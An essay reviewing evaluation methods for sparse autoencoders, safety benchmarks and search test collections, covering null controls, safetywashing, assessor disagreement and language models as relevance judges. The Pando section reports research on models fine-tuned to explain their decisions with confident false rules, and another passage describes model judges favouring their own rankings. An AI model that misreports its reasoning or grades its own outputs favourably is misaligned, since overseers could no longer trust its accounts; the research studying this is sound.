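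A poor set-up can thus hurt a new method as much as an old one. The re-examined neural recommenders ran with settings their inventors had chosen, but nobody had prepared the Gemma Scope labels for AxBench.

It is less clear which change helped. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Better labels and better features are more likely explanations than a change in steering strength. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's checks, their selected features steered better than random ones even with the old labels.

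Their comparison also has weaknesses. They tested their 50 best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts, so they showed that some SAE features steer well, but not that a user with a particular concept in mind will find one that does. The method also failed to steer a Llama model well. They copied the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new, simpler labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too if they had rerun it. Recommender researchers made the same mistake when they copied baseline scores from earlier papers.

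Jørgensen and Hansen complain that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a chatbot to talk about baseball, because the developers have already paid for that training and the user can choose whichever method works best.

The complaint is stronger if the researcher wants to know whether a feature's label is right. Prompting doesn't involve the feature, so its score doesn't help answer that question, and steering with a randomly chosen feature would be a better comparison. AxBench also used ordinary requests that a model would normally follow, so its results don't show whether prompting would still work better with a model that hides something or ignores its instructions.

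### Probing with SAE features

Steering may be an unusually hard test for SAEs. Probing should suit them better, because if each feature stands for one concept, a probe should need only a few features and few training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations, trying ten settings for each.

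Someone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose a method for each task as someone would in practice, by picking the method that did best on validation data, and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added.

With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't raise the average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, one SAE probe was no better when some training labels were wrong, and often worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts, with an AUC of 0.99,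 but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of them.

These results contradicted Bricken and colleagues' October 2024 claim that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. They had used a single dataset, which may have happened to suit SAEs. Their baseline may also have been weak. They took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and for the baseline they did the same with each number in the raw activations. Those numbers usually have no meaning individually, so their highest values aren't very informative.

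Kantamneni and colleagues tried several versions of this comparison. When both probes used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe used the whole text and the baseline still used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 19.6%. Adding a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to lowered that figure to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the baseline less of the text.

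SAEs also seemed good at finding faults in data. One feature could tell text by ChatGPT from text by people, with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers nearly credited SAEs with this discovery, but then found that an ordinary probe, run over other text, also responded most to punctuation. In another dataset, both methods found sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the baseline on those sentences, so SAEs did have some advantage. They are also convenient, because a public website already describes their features.

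Kantamneni and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier for the baselines but only one for the SAE features. They accept that SAE probes might outperform the baselines with more work, but ask researchers to put the same effort into the baselines. They mention a later study in which improved SAE probes did outperform baselines, but only baselines that read a single token.

### SAEs with random parts

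An SAE that performs worse than an ordinary probe may still have found real features. Researchers have often treated good scores on standard SAE tests as evidence of such features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used null controls to check this inference in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Three SAE variants each kept one part at or near random values during training. In the first, the decoder's directions were random, so the SAE had to rebuild activations from meaningless directions. In the second, the encoder was random, which largely fixed in advance which texts would activate each feature. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points.

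The table shows results for one SAE design in a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. For editing, the researchers copy feature values from a word such as "Tokyo" into "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success on these two goals.

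| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The probing result is the most damaging. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above guessing, and the version with a random decoder scored 0.19 above. The test picks whichever of an SAE's 73,728 features best fits a concept, and with that many to choose from, a few will fit by chance.

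Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their controls match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best control for each test, which is a random decoder for probing and a soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single control did equally well on every test. Across three layers of two models, trained SAEs were significantly better than controls in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

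The editing scores also need a null control, an edit that changes nothing. It would score about 0.5, because it would never move Paris to Japan but would always leave the language alone. The random decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than no edit. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so it means very little that the controls came close to it there.

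The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but it is not very random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity near zero. A direction that turns 37 degrees towards a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so the decoder can still learn a lot. A stricter version, limited to about 18 degrees, still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing, so the loose limit on turning can't explain the whole result.

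In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of their underlying features.

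These experiments count against the tests more than against SAEs. If a half-random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score can't show that the trained SAE found real features, though it may still have found some. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and offer their controls as a minimum check for new SAE designs.

### When a model explains itself

Safety researchers want white-box tools partly because what a model says about itself may be false. But when a tool uncovers a hidden behaviour, simply asking the model might have revealed it too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Pando* to separate cases where asking would have been enough from those where it wouldn't.

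They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and a rule depends on between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, others learned to explain them confidently with a false rule that used entirely different fields, and the rest did not learn to explain them.

Each AI investigator sees the same ten inputs with a model's decisions and tries to work out the rule behind them. A second language model then applies the proposed rule to new inputs, and the score is how often it predicts the original model's decision. One investigator gets only the ten examples, one also gets the model's explanations, and the others each get the output of a white-box tool for those ten inputs.

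| What the investigator gets besides the ten examples | No explanations trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, which estimates each field's influence on the decision | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which follows chains of features through the model | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

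When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it didn't, RelP improved on the examples alone by about four or five points. A simpler tool that also measures influence helped, but SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The margins of error are about two points either way.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

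$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

*Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. *D* is the set of examples, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. *I* measures how much someone who already has *D*, *V* and a new input *X* can learn from *W* about the decision *Y* on that input. If the model has truthfully explained its whole rule, *I* is zero, and even a perfect tool can't help predict *Y*.

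The experiment departs from this formula in one respect, since the investigators with white-box tools did not receive the model's explanations. The column for truthful models therefore compares the tools with the explanations, but doesn't show what a tool would add for an investigator who already had the explanation.

The tools that failed were mostly measuring the wrong thing. For the car-buying rules, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with 2% or less for the SAE-based tools. An AI coding agent then made 78 attempts over about 25 hours to build a better investigator. It improved on RelP by only one or two points and discarded its attempts to use SAE features, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the failures here than it was for AxBench.

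RelP's own advantage depends on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that lists possible rules of the right form, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. It used nothing from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. For models with false explanations, its score was practically the same as RelP's. The program had the advantage of being given the form of the rules, which a real investigator wouldn't know. But its score suggests that RelP partly makes up for a language model's poor use of the examples. RelP was still clearly better at identifying which fields mattered.

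The ten-example limit also affects the comparison. With only three examples, RelP was about ten points ahead of the investigator given nothing extra, and the gap narrowed as the number rose towards 50. Asking a chatbot more questions costs little, so giving each method the same number of examples doesn't always give them the same budget. A white-box tool is most valuable when questions are expensive or the behaviour is too rare for ordinary questions to reveal.

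### Capability as an explanation of safety scores

A safety benchmark usually scores a model rather than a method. Researchers need to check a high score against other explanations, most obviously that the model is more capable. A model that reads and reasons better will do better on most tests, including some that are supposed to measure safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score per model:

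$$c_i=\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s score on test *j*, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which chooses them to spread the models out as widely as possible. The weighted sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this sum and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the models are in the same order on both, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

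The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores answers to conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so by this measure the two supposed tests of alignment resembled ordinary capability tests. *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a summary of the work, reports high correlations for around half of the benchmarks examined. The researchers advised makers of safety benchmarks to publish this correlation.

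If a benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a higher score isn't evidence of safety work, because training a larger model would probably have raised it anyway. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since more capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random numbers would have one too.

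Capability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, but GPT-2 could not. A benchmark that counts completed harmful tasks may therefore give a good safety score to a model that is merely incompetent.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 with usable results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with each other. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

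One of these benchmarks is BBQ, often the only test of bias that companies report for a new model. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to their rankings on the other bias tests.

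Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability did not explain this pattern. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, fitted its own group better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

A shared format, like capability, can make a new benchmark correlate with an established one on an unrelated subject. Desai and colleagues compared refusal, reasoning and comprehension tests and found that format was a better predictor than subject of how similarly two tests ranked the models. Tests judged by a language model tended to agree with each other whatever their subject.

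A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can also change with the choice of models or measure, so the same benchmark can look like a capability test or not. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. But it was 0.71 on a measure that also counts how many unsafe records a model catches.

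The choice of models also misled Wang and colleagues. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Some safety scores contain information that capability can't explain. After adjusting for the models' knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about that behaviour, not about safety in general. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 19 models, and its plausible range is 0.17 to 0.97.

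R-Judge also fails a much simpler check, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time outscores five of the 21 models tested. The benchmark's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records called unsafe that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. The five models scored lower even though they can all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was best at recognising safe records, scored just 0.702.

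## Why disputed relevance judgments still rank search systems reliably

Even a comparison with strong baselines needs ground truth, the reference answers used to score both methods. In search, every TREC topic comes with a list of relevant documents, but each list records only one assessor's opinions, so search has less of an advantage over interpretability than it may seem to. Search researchers can still use the lists because they checked whether disagreements between assessors change which system scores best.

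### How much assessors disagree

Disagreement over relevance ended the first recorded test of search systems. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes how two organisations in the early 1950s each indexed the same 15,000 documents by its own method, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. Even after each had considered the other's choices, their agreement was only 30.9%. Later researchers avoided the dispute by using a single judge for each query, so their tests did not show how much other judges would have disagreed.

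The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Suppose two assessors read the same 100 documents and each marks ten as relevant, with six in common. Together they mark 14 documents, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, even though they agree about 92 of the 100. Overlap leaves out the 86 documents that both reject, because most documents in a pool are easy to reject.

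Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, examined how differences between assessors' relevance judgments affect TREC results. For each of 49 topics in the TREC-4 collection, the person who wrote the topic had already judged the pool of documents. Two more assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that person had marked relevant and 200 of those marked not relevant. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, report an overlap of 0.36 between assessors in this study.

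Published overlap figures vary with the method of calculation. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the original assessor and each of two others, but notes that the sample inflated these figures. The sample included 91% of the documents that the original assessor had judged relevant and only 14% of those judged irrelevant, so it missed most of the documents that only a second assessor would have judged relevant. For the whole pool, the estimates fall to 0.30 and 0.35. By all of these figures, assessors disagreed about at least half of the documents that either of them considered relevant.

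### Whether the order of systems survives

Thirty-three systems had searched the full TREC-4 collection. Voorhees scored them with different combinations of the three assessors' judgments, ranked them by mean average precision each time and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. Suppose one assessor's judgments rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and another's rank them A, C, B, D, E. The rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and differ only on B and C, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Like the rank correlations between safety and capability tests, tau runs from −1 to 1.

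Parry and colleagues list a tau of 0.89 for Voorhees's study, but a slide from NIST, which runs TREC, gives a mean of 0.938. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so different assessors would reverse the order of about 29 pairs by the first figure and 16 by the second. In another test, on TREC-6, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents. Their overlap with the TREC assessors was 33%, but the order of 74 systems again stayed mostly the same.

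Tau describes a whole ranking. Someone choosing between two systems needs to know how safe that particular comparison is, and for this Voorhees used the swap probability. With three assessors for each topic, a researcher can create many equally plausible sets of judgments by picking one of the three at random for every topic. After *s* such draws, the swap probability for systems *i* and *j* is

$$P_{\mathrm{swap}}(i,j)=\frac{\min(B_{ij},B_{ji})}{s}$$

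where *B* with the subscript *ij* is the number of draws in which *i* scored higher than *j*. If one system wins 9,300 of 10,000 draws, the swap probability is 0.07. It can't exceed 0.5, at which point the choice of assessors decides the winner as a coin toss would.

Voorhees's result agreed with earlier ones. In 1968 Lesk and Salton found an overlap of about 30% between two sets of judgments, yet both sets produced the same ranking of three search techniques. In 1970 Cleverdon had three experts rejudge documents for 42 questions, and the resulting rankings of 19 indexing methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. However, Saracevic could find only seven studies of whether differences in judgments change rankings, and they include exceptions.

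### Which disagreements cancel out

Disagreement between assessors does little harm to a ranking of search engines when it affects all of them about equally, but it can change the ranking when it depends on how an engine finds its documents. Suppose one engine returns seven relevant documents for a topic and another returns five. If a stricter assessor rejects two from each list, the first engine still leads, five to three. Now suppose a different assessor rejects every document that doesn't contain the words of the query. If the first engine found four of its seven documents by recognising other wordings, and the second found all five by matching words, the second engine now leads, five to three.

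Averaging over many topics helps with harmless disagreements, because an assessor's odd decisions favour different systems on different topics. Burgin found in 1992 that four sets of judgments gave much the same results across 100 queries but often gave different results on individual queries. In a 1996 study with only seven queries, changing the judgments changed which of two techniques came first, though the techniques' scores were close.

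Averaging doesn't help when the standard of relevance changes. In 2001 Voorhees asked assessors to separate highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general.

Assessors who accept too many documents may also do more damage than those who accept too few. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which conservative assessors left the ranking of systems stable and liberal ones disrupted it. One possible reason is that most pooled documents are irrelevant, so even a low rate of wrong acceptances adds many false positives. TREC-4's original assessors accepted about 8% of the pool, or 80 documents in every 1,000. Wrongly accepting 5% of the other 920 would add 46 irrelevant documents to those 80.

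Tau can also be high when a single system's rank changes a lot. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) describes TREC-COVID, a collection built in stages during the pandemic. After a second round of judging added more documents, the organisers rescored the first round's 143 submissions. For rankings by precision over the top five results, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.945, but one submission moved 33 places.

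### A modern collection

Voorhees's assessors worked from topics with a title, a description and a paragraph on what to count as relevant. Many newer collections provide only a short query. The passage collection of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, which researchers often use to test neural rankers, has 43 queries taken from Bing's logs, and assessors grade short passages from 0 to 3. Parry and colleagues tested whether system rankings still stay stable under these conditions when assessors disagree.

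Each query went to two of eight search researchers, who regraded every passage that the original assessor had given at least a 1, plus a sample of the rest. They also wrote down how they interpreted each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one imagined someone who has a sibling with cerebral palsy and wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needs only the specific types, and rejected nearly every passage.

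The overlap was 0.15, far below Voorhees's 0.36. Most of the difference comes from the finer scale, on which a 1 and a 2 count as a disagreement. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Tau was 0.897 with the old and new judgments mixed and 0.879 with the new ones alone. The main result from the 1990s therefore held for vaguer queries, shorter texts and neural rankers.

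The ranking held less well for some of the newest systems. Older keyword engines barely moved, but systems that used GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues had suspected that years of work on one popular collection would fit systems to its assessors' opinions. This can happen without anyone training on the test queries, because researchers keep the designs that score well and use high-scoring models to produce training data for the next ones. The collection does not react to the systems, unlike an attacker, who would react to a defence.

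However, the fall of the GPT-4o rankings is weak evidence for this explanation, because the same model was more stable when it reordered the results of a better first search. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is that models which read a whole list at once are influenced by its initial order. RankZephyr, a model trained specifically to avoid this influence, often rose under the new judgments.

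Parry and colleagues also estimated how well a person could rank passages in this collection. They sorted the passages for each query by the average of the two annotators' grades, then scored that ranking against the original judgments, as they would a search engine's. The nDCG over the first ten results was 0.81, with a margin of about 0.05. Voorhees had remarked years earlier that people can't reach the theoretical maximum of 1. The best rankers they knew of, including RankZephyr, scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

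They argue from this that a test collection can expire. If careful people score 0.81 because they interpret some queries differently from the original assessor, a system that scores 0.85 may only have become better at guessing that assessor's interpretations. But 0.81 isn't a strict ceiling, because it comes from pairs of annotators, and a system that has learned what most searchers want could predict a third person's opinion better than two individuals can. A score above 0.81 wouldn't prove that a system had fitted the assessor's quirks, but researchers couldn't safely call it progress without new judgments.

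The collection was still useful for measuring improvements in recall. When Parry and colleagues counted only judged passages, the annotators' first 100 results contained 86% of the relevant ones. The four systems they compared, including the GPT-4o rankings, found between 65% and 69%.

### Language models as assessors

Human judging is slow and expensive. The re-annotation studies suggest that one person's relevance judgments can replace another's without much effect on the ranking, so perhaps a language model's cheaper judgments can too. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), Thomas and colleagues found that language models labelled documents about as well as TREC assessors and much better than crowd workers. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rahmani, Siro and colleagues collected 42 sets of relevance judgments made with language models. Many of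 these sets produced consistent rankings of search systems, although the absolute scores differed.

Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, a tool that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o for relevance grades, to grade the results of 75 systems submitted to a TREC track in 2024. Tau between the system rankings from UMBRELA and from human assessors was 0.89, the same value Parry and colleagues list for two sets of human assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the tool could replace fully manual judging.

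Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagree. They first object that weak systems inflate tau, because any judge can tell a very bad system from a good one. Among the 20 best systems tau was only 0.51, which means that the two rankings ordered about 24% of pairs differently. Comparisons among the top systems are the ones that matter, because people usually use a collection to find out whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But the top systems are close together, and human assessors had judged only 27 queries. Two groups of people might also have disagreed more about the top 20 than about all 75, and Clarke and Dietz give no figure for that.

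Their main objection is that the evaluation is circular. A language model that grades documents for relevance does the same job as a search engine that ranks them. If a developer adds the model to an engine as its last step, the engine puts the documents the model grades highest at the top, and then gets an excellent score from the same model whether or not people would agree. Clarke's team submitted a ranking built this way to the 2024 track, using GPT-4o to grade and compare documents gathered from 15 preliminary searches. It came 5th by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by the human assessors'.

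Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this. They reordered all the submitted results by UMBRELA's grades and ranked the systems again, once using those grades and once using human judgments.

| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, as submitted | Tau after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
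| Best 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The negative figure is the most striking but deserves the least weight, because five systems make only ten pairs, of which seven were reversed. Reordering all the results by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, which would lower agreement between any two judges. The difference in scores is harder to explain away. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, using UMBRELA's judgments, but between 0.68 and 0.72 using people's.

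In the simulation, reordering results with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems according to human judgments, so its grades do contain useful information about relevance. Developers will therefore want to build such models into their engines, and once they do, the same model can no longer provide independent judgments.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested circularity directly in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*. They used eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder the results of a first search, as assessors. Rank1-14B reached a tau of 0.937 with human assessors on the 2022 Deep Learning collection, compared with 0.905 for UMBRELA. Meng and colleagues then had each re-ranker judge nine systems: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The re-rankers tended to score their own results highest, followed by those of models from the same family.

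A high tau on past submissions therefore doesn't show that a judge will be fair to a system that resembles it. The teams that took part in 2022 could not have used Rank1, a more recent model, so its preference for its own results could not have affected that tau. The problem also extends beyond exact copies of the judge. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) reports an earlier finding that language model judges favour rankers built on language models, though the same work found no systematic bias against AI-written text.

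Language models, like people, can also be too liberal or too strict in judging relevance. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested models on Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the relevant passages. On one set of queries, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recognised 90% of the relevant articles but correctly rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini recognised 57% and rejected 81%. Both models are now old and small, so these error rates are weak evidence about current ones. When asked to mark the useful text, models had trouble if only a short passage in a long article was relevant. A model can therefore label an article correctly without finding the passage that makes it relevant.

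The choice of measure also matters. On a Brazilian Portuguese collection, *NormasTCU* (2026) found that a language model's judgments were good enough to compare systems by nDCG over ten results or by how high the first relevant document appeared, but not by precision or recall over the same ten results. The model also tended to grade documents too generously. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* reports that in a large comparison using UMBRELA, rankings matched human ones less well on individual topics than on average. Rankings from different human assessors also agreed less well on individual topics.

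Researchers can reasonably use a language model to help judge relevance when the systems they are comparing don't contain that model or a close relative of it, provided that they check the rankings against human judgments using the same measure. The case for replacing human judges with a language model in a reusable test collection is much weaker, because nobody knows which models the search engines later tested on it will contain.

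### What a stable ranking can and cannot show

A reference standard doesn't have to be correct to be useful for comparing systems, but researchers must measure whether the ranking it produces is stable. To do that, they need at least two independent sets of labels for some of the test items. They must include the kind of system they want to compare, and look separately at the best systems and at any whose rank changes a lot between label sets. A rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.9 from the 1990s doesn't show that rankings will be stable with a new collection, measure or type of ranker. The same applies to other reference standards, including those for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

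A ranking can be perfectly stable and still be based on the wrong measure. If a benchmark scored search engines by the length of the documents they return, any two assessors who counted the words correctly would produce identical rankings, with a tau of 1. Relevance judgments are a far better standard, but they have a similar limit. TREC-style tests treat a document on the right topic as useful, which Voorhees lists among the criticisms of the method. If every assessor accepts an out-of-date article because it is on topic, rejudging the collection won't reveal the problem.

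Hidden bias is just as hard to rule out. Voorhees warned in 2020 that nobody knows how to prove a set of judgments unbiased. In one of her examples, an automatic method chose which documents the assessors would read for a topic with 324 relevant documents. A third of the relevant documents it found came from a single system, at the expense of the others. Even if more assessors had read the same documents and agreed on every one, the collection would still have favoured that system.

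## Substitutes for ground truth in interpretability

Anyone can read a document and judge whether it answers a query, so search researchers could check one assessor's judgments against another's. A researcher studying a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can read the texts that activate a feature and guess what they have in common, but can't look inside the model to see whether the guess is right. Interpretability researchers therefore have to score their tools in other ways, and have tried indirect measures of quality, artificial data, behaviours planted in models, and predictions of what a model will do.

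### Several explanations for one model

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe trained on the activations could still tell positive reviews from negative better than chance.

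Running the same analysis on a random network catches false discoveries like this one, much as Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs to check SAE tests. It doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a trained model equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations. It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified stand-in for the model *M*, which has to predict the answers to questions such as "what would the model write if we switched off these neurons?" The explanation's error is

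$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(M),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where *q* is a question drawn from a chosen set *μ*, *q(M)* is the model's real answer, *S* is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the difference between the two. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and two groups of neurons, A and B, can each produce that answer alone. To find the circuit, the part of the network that does this job, a researcher switches off everything except a proposed group and checks whether the model still answers "Paris". Both groups pass this test with zero error, and neither is a simpler explanation than the other.

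The researcher can settle this by asking what happens when only one group is switched off. With only A off, the first explanation predicts that the model will fail, but B still produces "Paris". With only B off, A still produces it, so the only explanation left is that either group is enough. More varied questions help in cases like this, where the model has spare routes to the same answer. If the candidate explanations are so flexible that many of them fit any data, researchers have to limit which explanations they allow. Asking fewer questions can't help in either case, because fewer questions can't rule out more explanations.

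Such ties are common in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal workings.

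Real language models may sometimes be less ambiguous. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers pretrained models from three families. The researchers took the group of neurons that an ordinary demonstration would report as responsible for an answer and tested every subset. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. But the results also depended on how the researchers switched neurons off. Setting the activations to zero gave completely different results from replacing them with activations from another input, even for the same neurons.

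How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that answers the relevant questions correctly is enough for predicting or controlling a model, but identifying the algorithm the model runs requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Indirect measures of quality

New SAE designs often differ from old ones in small ways, such as a different penalty in training. Researchers commonly compare them using SAEBench, a collection of tests that each measure something a good SAE should be able to do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of these tests.

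- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept using only the few SAE features that fit it best. It uses five datasets.
- sae-probes does the same with the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.
- Autointerp asks one language model to describe a feature and another to predict, from the description, which texts activate it.
- RAVEL uses features to change one fact in the model's answers, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language.
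- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for example on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

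Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores was noise in the test. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
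| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
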